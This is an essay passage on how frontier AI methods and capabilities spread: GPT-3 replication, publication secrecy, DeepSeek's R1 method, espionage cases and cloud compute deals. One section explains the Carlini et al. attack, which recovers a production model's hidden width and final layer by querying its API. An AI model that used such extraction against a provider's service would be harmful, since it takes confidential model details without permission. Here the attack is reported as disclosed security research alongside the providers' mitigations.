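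Compute can be a bigger obstacle than these cost shares suggest, because Cottier and colleagues count only the value a model's chips lost during development, not their purchase price. On this basis, hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, but buying the hardware cost about $800 million. A company that already owns a data centre mostly faces the first cost, while a newcomer has to rent chips or pay the full purchase price.

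### What Google and DeepMind lacked

Google and DeepMind, which were separate research groups at the time, already had the chips, engineers and data for a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with scale. OpenAI published evidence of that predictability in January 2020, in a paper on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute. GPT-3 then demonstrated the result of scaling up.

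Cottier ranks factors that made a GPT-3-like model easier or more likely to appear without being strictly necessary. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities comes first, followed by sponsored compute and open-source training tools. Compute could still be the main obstacle, because publicity can only lead a developer to train a large model if the developer can afford to.

OpenAI did not seek publicity for GPT-3 at first. It wrote the paper to avoid hype, published no blog post with it and, by Cottier's estimate, held it back for about four months. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak for six weeks after the paper came out. Then, in mid-July 2020, people with early access to OpenAI's service began posting examples on Twitter, including working software that GPT-3 had written, and searches peaked within about two weeks.

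It is much less clear whether this attention changed what Google and DeepMind did. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had already started scaling up its language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Another researcher thought GPT-3 had probably moved other companies forward by about a year. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but did not think it had surprised leading researchers. Cottier could not separate the effect of the publicity from the effects of the paper itself or of anything insiders had heard beforehand. The testimony is better evidence that knowing about GPT-3 mattered than that hype did.

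His best guess is that this knowledge brought forward Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18. He began by asking how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than people would have expected. The average trend in training compute implied that it was 25 months early, the upper edge of the trend implied 2 months, and the researcher's remark implied 12. He gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

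0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

He then cut the 11 months to 6, partly because of Turc's answer and partly because interest in language models had been growing since 2018.

Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the one on scaling laws, another developer would have taken about six months (1 to 18) to find GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them. He is reusing his earlier estimate, so the two should not count as independent support for each other. The main evidence that nobody else was about to publish the same result is that the next comparable model to become public, from the South Korean company Naver, appeared a year after GPT-3.

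### What Meta and EleutherAI gained

Meta and EleutherAI knew what they wanted to build, so practical help mattered more to them. EleutherAI was formed to replicate GPT-3, and most contributors to its 20-billion-parameter model worked on it part-time. CoreWeave, a new cloud company, provided the chips for free because it wanted to test its hardware and learn what training a large model required. French research agencies also sponsored BLOOM with about €3 million of computing time. In the West, though, sponsored compute had only helped smaller groups reach roughly where the leading companies had been in 2020.

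*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes how EleutherAI trained a model using free software and settings OpenAI had published. The team used 96 A100 chips and software built on Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, both free. Searching for good hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, was impractical, so they based theirs on the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had not trained a model of exactly the same size, so they chose a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, between those OpenAI had published for models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They copied the batch size, the amount of text the model processes in each step, from GPT-3.

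Cottier estimated what each kind of disclosure saved, or would have saved if OpenAI had made it:

| Information | Did OpenAI publish it? | Estimated effect (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Yes | Saved 8% of the compute needed to replicate GPT-3 (1–20%) |
| Training code | No | Would have saved EleutherAI two months (1–6 months) and Meta two weeks (1–6 weeks) |
| Training data and the code to process it | No | Would have saved EleutherAI four weeks (1–10 weeks) |

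The 8% figure rests on very little evidence. Cottier's intuition was that finding good hyperparameters takes 35% of a project's compute, while a researcher with experience of large models suggested about 10%. He gave the researcher's view three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%, and then halved it because developers could have started from the settings of other published models. He also gives different estimates of how much time GPT-3's hyperparameters saved EleutherAI, with one month in his summary and two weeks in the more detailed analysis.

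The estimates for code and data are also guesses, but the difference between Meta and EleutherAI is plausible. Meta had more engineers and more experience, so it could write the missing code faster. EleutherAI lost about three months to missing code and data, on a project of more than a year. Cottier does not think any of these details significantly affected Google or DeepMind, which already had their own code and data.

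A better method can save far more than the details of an existing one. In March 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which predict a model's loss, L (its error in predicting text), from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of about 2.00 under the Chinchilla scaling law. A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 1.05 × 10²³ for the smaller model. A developer could therefore match GPT-3's predicted loss with a third of the compute, although equal loss does not guarantee equal performance on every task.

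The Chinchilla paper came too late for Meta's OPT-175B, which was already trained, but it put GPT-3's level within reach of much smaller groups. Cottier estimates that EleutherAI had used 9.3 × 10²² FLOP to train its 20-billion-parameter model. The 6 × N × D rule, applied to the training run Black and colleagues describe, gives a lower figure of about 5.7 × 10²². By either estimate, EleutherAI had already used more than half the compute needed to match GPT-3 with Chinchilla's method. By December 2022, Cottier thought a group like EleutherAI could probably match GPT-3 if it collected enough text.

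### Diffusion cascades

None of these developers had access to GPT-3's parameters or training code. They built their own versions using tools, data and papers that others had published, often for unrelated reasons. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of things that help produce a model leads to the spread of similar models, even though the original developer keeps its own private.

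In 2019 Nvidia released the code for Megatron, a language model based heavily on GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. In 2021 Nvidia and its collaborators published improved code and a paper explaining how to divide the training of very large models across thousands of chips. OpenAI had kept its own training software private, but EleutherAI, Meta, AI21 Labs and the BLOOM project were able to use Megatron code instead. Nvidia had a commercial reason to release the code, because it helps people train models on Nvidia's chips.

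Data spread in a similar way. EleutherAI had no access to GPT-3's training data, so its members, working without funding, compiled and published the Pile, 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. Meta then used part of it to train OPT-175B. Cottier scored the causes of these cascades from 1 to 5 by how much they had sped up diffusion. He gave software tools a 5, accumulated published insights and details a 4, and smaller open models and datasets a 3 each.

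Conversation also helped. Stella Biderman, one of the leaders of EleutherAI's project, told Cottier that the team had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone making an estimate from published documents alone will miss this help or attribute it to the documents.

A single developer has limited control over a cascade. OpenAI could withhold GPT-3's code, but it could not stop Nvidia from publishing a substitute. This may limit how much one developer's secrecy can slow the race.

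### Would more compute have been enough?

EleutherAI's project comes closest in the study to testing whether compute or expertise held followers back. Sid Black, its largest contributor, said that the team had run short of compute and would probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips. After reading a draft of Cottier's analysis, he put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40–50%. Cottier suspected that this was overconfident, because training a model nearly nine times larger would have caused problems the team had not yet met. Cottier's own estimates are hard to reconcile: in one place he considers it more than 20% likely that the team would have succeeded by February 2022 with enough compute, and in another he is 65% confident that it could have. Black's doubts about the team's skill suggest that compute's place at the top of the ranking is less secure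 than it appears from the cost figures.

The set of cases is also incomplete, because it would not include a developer that matched GPT-3 and told nobody. One reader of the study guessed that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees who had worked on GPT-3, had matched it internally by mid-2021. They would not have needed publicity or published hyperparameters, because they brought the knowledge with them. The judgement that Meta succeeded depends on Cottier's threshold for a replication. Meta's OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, and 2% was the largest gap he allowed. He calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and some readers thought OPT-175B was noticeably worse at useful tasks.

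All nine cases are language models from a period of about two years. Cottier roughly guesses that if they turned out not to generalise, the probabilities he gave his broader claims would change by 20 percentage points on average. Outside the study, small developers matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's text-to-image system, much faster than anyone copied GPT-3. When a reader asked why, Cottier pointed to Stable Diffusion, one of the rival systems, which took about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and ran on the newer A100 chips. On his figures, training it could have cost as little as 1/36 as much as GPT-3's final training run. That fits his view that compute was the main obstacle, though he had not checked whether image models were also easier to build.

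## How do methods spread when their inventors do not publish them?

OpenAI published many details about GPT-3. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it gave test scores but withheld the model's size, architecture, training data, training method and compute, citing competition and safety. Other American developers have since disclosed less about their best models too. But they still publish a lot of research, and methods can also spread in other ways.

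### What leading developers still publish

Albergotti reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (2024) that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Anthropic said it would keep publishing all its safety research but was holding back capabilities findings for competitive reasons. Meta, the exception at the time, published its research and released its Llama models. But in 2025 it released Llama 4 without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

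The most detailed account of a change in publication policy is an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the opening of the story, which relies on seven current and former researchers. Three of the former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. The sources are anonymous, and a paper that embarrasses Gemini may contain nothing a rival could use, so the embargo's effect on the spread of methods is hard to judge.

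Google has also been slower to document its products. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that a simplified six-page card followed three weeks later.

Paper counts show a modest decline. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, crediting each institution for its share of a paper's authors. Google DeepMind had 969, Microsoft 369, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. They found "some evidence" that output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Possible reasons include secrecy and DeepMind's change from a pure research laboratory to one also responsible for the Gemini product, which would leave its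 staff less time for papers. More recently, PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relayed a Financial Times report that Google had reassigned most of the researchers behind the original papers on AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, within a year.

Industry's share of conference papers has also fallen, but the decline started too early for the race that followed ChatGPT to explain all of it. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry funded 11% of papers at ten AI conferences in 2020 and 9% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. They caution that companies may have moved to other channels, such as preprints. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers from five conferences and found that the share with an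 industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Those conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so a smaller share need not mean fewer industry papers.

Published papers have become more open. Coakley's team found that the share of empirical papers with shared code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and that from 2018 papers with industry authors tended to document their experiments more thoroughly than purely academic ones. The team suggests that companies may now submit mainly work that resembles academic research, or release code once it no longer gives them an edge. If so, a count of papers understates how much useful knowledge is withheld, because the missing papers are the ones rivals would most like to read. Similarly, Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti in 2024 that big companies still published many papers but were less likely to reveal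 how their most advanced models worked.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, including the data and compute used to build them, their risks and their effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and that of the French company Mistral fell from 55 to 18. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

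Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. In 2024 every company had submitted its own report, which tends to raise scores, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to gather information on Mistral and five other companies themselves. Some companies also stopped disclosing particular facts, which is a more reliable sign of less openness. AI21 Labs disclosed its flagship model's training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the index's top scorers.

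Academics still publish their research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, to academic institutions and 1,425 to companies. Google and Microsoft published the most of any institution, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing. But universities are short of compute. Zhang said that even Stanford researchers often lacked enough for a doctoral thesis. They can publish an idea that works in a small model, but Alex Paino's experience at OpenAI suggests that many such ideas fail at scale. A company that reads the paper must still pay to test whether the idea works in a large model.

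Chinese developers are harder to classify. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' parameters, but both scored in the bottom half of the index because they disclose little about areas such as data and compute. DeepSeek still published a valuable method with R1, despite its low score.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. In an accompanying post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through problems in a long "chain of thought". Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI did more of this training and as the model spent longer on each answer. The post included several complete chains of thought, in which the model tried an approach, noticed a mistake and started again.

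OpenAI withheld the learning algorithm, the training problems, the way it rewarded answers and how much compute it used. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning and listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full reasoning.

Outsiders had to guess what OpenAI had left out. In December 2024 Chinese researchers published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1, with search through many possible solutions as one of its four main components. DeepSeek tried a form of search and a second model that graded each step of the reasoning, and reported that neither worked well for it. OpenAI may still have used these methods, but a rival could reach similar results without working out exactly what OpenAI had done.

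DeepSeek published R1 and its training method on 20 January 2025. It started with an existing model, V3, gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. Its learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same problem and compares them. If an answer earns reward r, its advantage is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

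Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a problem. The 4 right answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and nobody has to write out or grade the reasoning. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

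This procedure alone raised V3's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students from 15.6% to 71.0%. The resulting model's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples and further rounds of training. By DeepSeek's own measurements, the finished R1 scored 79.8% on the competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1, but o1 remained ahead on a test of graduate-level science.

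R1 followed OpenAI's announcement of o1 by a little over four months, and DeepSeek had previewed a reasoning model just ten weeks after o1. It could move so fast partly because it already had much of what it needed. It had published its learning algorithm in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1. Arbel and Tokson note that V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, so it may also have learned something from OpenAI's models.

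According to Arbel and Tokson, researchers had long speculated that letting models think for longer would unlock new capabilities. They may be right that seeing o1 redirected competitors' efforts, but they offer no testimony from inside DeepSeek, and its earlier work suggests it might have developed a similar model anyway, somewhat later. Their claim that o1 moved the contest from compute to algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate instead of following, seems overstated because reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute.

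DeepSeek's paper then made the basic method available to everyone, including developers that had not worked it out themselves. A method that several companies can find stays secret only until one of them publishes it.

### Staff moves, conversation and theft

Even after DeepSeek published its recipe for R1, companies paid heavily for people who had worked on o1. In mid-2025 Meta hired Trapit Bansal, one of o1's main contributors, and Shengjia Zhao, whom it made chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta would have had less reason to pay so much if the published recipe were all that mattered. But it may have been paying for general ability, so the hires do not show how much knowledge of OpenAI's methods the new staff brought.

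Researchers also leave universities for companies. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the following year as ten-year veterans with an average number of citations. Such moves bring academic knowledge into companies, but little knowledge comes back if the companies publish less.

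Informal conversations leave few records. One documented case is EleutherAI's discussions with researchers at larger companies while it was trying to match GPT-3. Another became public in 2024, when The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, but researchers' written discussions can be valuable on their own.

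The best-documented theft took place at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While secretly involved with technology companies in China, he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of those chips work as one supercomputer. Papers tend to omit this kind of engineering detail. The verdict establishes that he took the files, but not that anyone used them to train a better model.

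Arbel and Tokson expect a true race between the United States and China to involve more espionage, because private companies keep their models in networked data centres that are easier to penetrate than classified nuclear facilities. They add that some breaches may have gone undetected. Known cases therefore give only a lower limit on how much theft has contributed to the spread of methods.

### Working backwards from a product

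A product can reveal more than its developer intends. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out a hidden feature of several OpenAI models just by sending them queries.

Their method uses the last step of a language model's calculation. The model multiplies an internal list of h numbers, where h is the model's width, by a matrix to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens, while h may be only 2,000. The lists of 50,000 scores can then vary in only 2,000 independent directions, however many prompts a customer sends, so counting the directions reveals h. The researchers recovered essentially the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They also found the width of the more capable GPT-3.5 Turbo.

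A model's width is useful to know but does not reveal its training data or method. OpenAI and Google also changed their services to make the attack harder.

Rivals can learn much more when a developer releases a model's parameters and describes its training. Arbel and Tokson repeat reports that Meta set up "war rooms" of engineers to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after R1's release. Meta apparently thought this was worth a substantial effort even though it already had the paper and the parameters.

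### How long does a secret last?

Outsiders rarely know when a company discovered a method, so any estimate of how long it stayed secret depends on the starting date chosen. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI staff saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough, and in July 2024 that Q* had become Strawberry, the reasoning project behind o1. R1 came four months after o1's announcement but 14 months after the first report of Q*. The 14-month figure may be too long, because OpenAI's early results were probably far from a finished method. The four-month figure covers only how long OpenAI kept its lead after the result was public.

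Google DeepMind's six-month embargo gives a rough idea of how long the company thinks a paper stays valuable. Six months would make little sense if it expected a method to be worth hiding for years, unless the embargo was a compromise with researchers who wanted to publish. Ben Cottier's central estimate for GPT-3 was also six months, but the match does little to support either number, because he was estimating how long rediscovery takes and DeepMind was deciding how long to wait before publishing.

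People who think secrecy hardly matters can point to these short periods. A method such as reinforcement learning on checkable problems can be described in a few sentences, and rivals can see from a successful product that the method is worth trying. This argument is weaker for the many small improvements in how a model is trained. Rivals cannot tell from a product which of them helped, and no single one is important enough to hunt for.

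Small improvements can still add up. Suppose that Alder, the larger of the two hypothetical companies, has ten unpublished techniques, each of which makes its training 15% more efficient. Together they make training about four times as efficient (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4). With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, a rival without them falls almost seven months further behind (log 4 ÷ log 12 = 0.56 years). If the rival discovers five of the ten, it still loses more than three months. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the gains from separate techniques partly overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

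Mertens and colleagues measured differences between developers, which are some evidence that lasting advantages of this kind exist, though the estimates for frontier companies are very imprecise. Meta's hiring after R1 also suggests that such advantages exist.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies do not leak. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, enormous investment and practical manufacturing skill. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, public access to models and the poaching of researchers. Their argument is convincing for a method like o1's, but less so for the details of running a large training job, which are closer to manufacturing skill and which developers increasingly leave out of their papers. To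 learn those details, a rival may need to hire someone who has done the work or use its own compute to rediscover them.

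## Do compute deals and cloud partnerships speed the race up?

Rediscovering a rival's methods takes compute, and not every developer can supply its own. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have the money and credit history to buy chips and build data centres. Younger companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have to rely on others, as Muppidi and Huang explain in *Future in motion*, and get most of their compute through partnerships. The cloud company takes a stake in the developer and gets rights to its models. It may also offer a discount and receive a share of the developer's revenue, a commitment to spend much of the investment on its cloud, or a promise not to use another cloud.

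### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 it announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer, which it ranked among the five most powerful publicly known, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on chips in a Microsoft cluster. By October 2024 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, according to press reports cited in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission. OpenAI had promised to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft had a right to some of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. Microsoft could also build on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

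Exclusivity gave OpenAI a dedicated supplier, but OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft built. In October 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) lists deals that OpenAI announced within months: a $300 billion, five-year contract with Oracle and agreements for 10 gigawatts of compute with Nvidia and 6 gigawatts with AMD.

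In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership. Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's restructured business, then worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal but kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It also kept rights to the confidential methods behind them through 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue such a system without OpenAI.

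OpenAI could now buy compute from anyone, while Microsoft could still use methods that OpenAI does not publish. A compute partnership can therefore spread methods as well as supply chips, so it is hard to separate compute from research as causes of the race.

### The FTC's study

The FTC staff had unusual access to the companies' own documents. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about three partnerships, using a power that does not require it to suspect an offence. Until September 2024 the companies provided information including their agreements, the strategic reasoning behind them and their analyses of competition. Staff added public information up to January 2025. The partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, by the FTC's count, and the three cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon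 and Alphabet, also build their own AI models.

Staff found that the developers received discounts, some significantly larger than certain advertised discounts. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. Another document, from 2023, described a growing number of start-ups that the company could not serve when they needed short bursts of computing power. Staff did not establish whether that shortage lasted.

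The findings on sensitive information are more relevant to how methods spread. Documents from at least one partnership showed that the cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, a form of distillation. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Cloud companies also saw details of their partners' models, development methods, finances and future computing needs. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive.

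Staff could describe what the agreements allowed, but not how much they changed the pace of development. They studied only three partnerships and collected no documents from other developers or cloud companies. They anonymised or blacked out many details, so a reader often cannot tell which company a finding concerns. They could not say whether the partners' discounts were better than the ones other large customers negotiated privately. They said the study was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and listed effects on competition only as "areas to watch".

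Reactions on both sides went further than the evidence. In the FTC's press release, then-chair Lina Khan said that such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* argued that the study contained no disturbing findings. Two commissioners partly dissented, as the title of Ferguson (2025), *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, indicates. Staff did not test for harm to competition, so the study cannot show whether such harm exists.

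### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's early partnerships sent much of the investors' money back to them. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Google invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. By November 2025 Anthropic's spending commitments had grown well beyond the investments. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reports that Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft, while Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion between them.

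Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, then rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published it on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The table uses Tom's Hardware's figures, except that the Google minimum is the higher one from the first amendment, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

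| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, with more capacity from 2027 | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
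| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not lease a site in time |
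| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD |

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay commitments, so Anthropic owes the minimum even if it leaves the machines idle. The SpaceX figure is a ceiling. Adding floors to ceilings produces a number that is neither, and journalists made different choices about what to add because Anthropic left its own total blank in the first version of the filing:

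- **About $450 billion.** The Wall Street Journal's figure, quoted by the blog thezvi, covers cloud contracts in an earlier draft.
- **$475 billion.** This total from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, covers the contracts with Amazon, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda. Chip leases raise it to as much as $750 billion.
- **At least $518 billion.** Reuters took this estimate of spending over a decade from a confidential draft, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.
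- **$542–567 billion.** Fortune's figure, relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, combines $417 billion of agreements with $125–150 billion of further capacity that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031.
- **$782–807 billion.** Tom's Hardware added up every contract in the table and the same $125–150 billion of later capacity.

Anthropic's disclosed total on 10 November was $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and some payments running to 2045, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. This total excludes the $125–150 billion of later capacity, so it is not simply an update of the Tom's Hardware sum. Not all of it is firm. Of the $895.4 billion disclosed a week earlier, about $213.8 billion was subject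 to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval.

Anthropic rents compute from another frontier developer, SpaceX, which owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude. The arrangement began in May 2026 at the $1.25 billion a month reported in Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power*. It has since grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expects to reach in December. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that either company can give notice once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027. If either did so on the first possible day, the contracts would end in late April and late June. Anthropic would then pay less than $22 billion from December onwards (seven months at $3.1 billion), a small part of the headline $120.5 billion.

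Deals like these could speed up the race by letting a developer train larger models, keeping more contenders at the frontier, forcing developers to earn enough to pay for the capacity, or prompting rivals to sign deals of their own.

### Who gets the chips

Compute seems to have contributed the most to gains at the frontier, so a developer with more of it should be able to build a better model. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of compute capacity in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. Most of the new capacity could go towards better models. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic does not disclose how it will divide its future capacity.

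But chips and electricity are scarce, so some of the computing power one buyer gains is no longer available to others. Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, said in September that there was "a huge shortage of the power and labour needed". Erik Bernhardsson, whose company Modal sells computing power, told Muppidi and Huang that Anthropic was "gobbling up a lot of the capacity".

The effect of moving chips between companies depends on who had them before. Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical leader, has 100 units of compute and Birch has 10, and that both companies' effective compute still grows twelvefold a year. If a deal moves 5 units from Birch to Alder, Alder reaches each level of capability only about a week sooner (log 1.05 ÷ log 12 = 0.02 years), while Birch loses half its compute and reaches each level more than three months later. If 10 units go from Alder to Birch instead, Birch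 reaches each level more than three months sooner and Alder is delayed by about two weeks. When the supply of chips is fixed, deals therefore change the gap between companies much more than they advance the frontier.

A transfer can still raise total output if the buyer has better uses for the chips. SpaceX said in its share-sale filing that it had "sufficient capacity" for its own models and its customers, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Anthropic was turning away demand at the time. If both accounts are right, Anthropic probably used the chips more intensively than SpaceX would have.

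The supply of computing power can grow over several years, and long contracts help pay for that growth. For example, Nscale's six-year contract with Anthropic covers about 460 megawatts at a campus in West Virginia, where Nscale will install new Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. In a separate $63 billion deal, three banks and the investment company Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic.

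Broadcom has made that deal safer for the lenders by guaranteeing part of their money. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion (0.725 × 40 − 15). Its liability could reach about $43 billion. Without the guarantee, lenders would probably have charged more or financed less construction.

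This is the most convincing way that deals advance the frontier, but money cannot remove every bottleneck. Anthropic lists delayed power connections, legal challenges and chip shortages among its risks. If chip factories are running at full capacity, another contract mostly determines who gets chips first.

### How many contenders

Anthropic might not have stayed at the frontier without its partners. Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest in the company, when it was only two years old. If compute largely determines which companies can compete, as Epoch AI concluded, partnerships let some new companies compete with the owners of the largest data centres.

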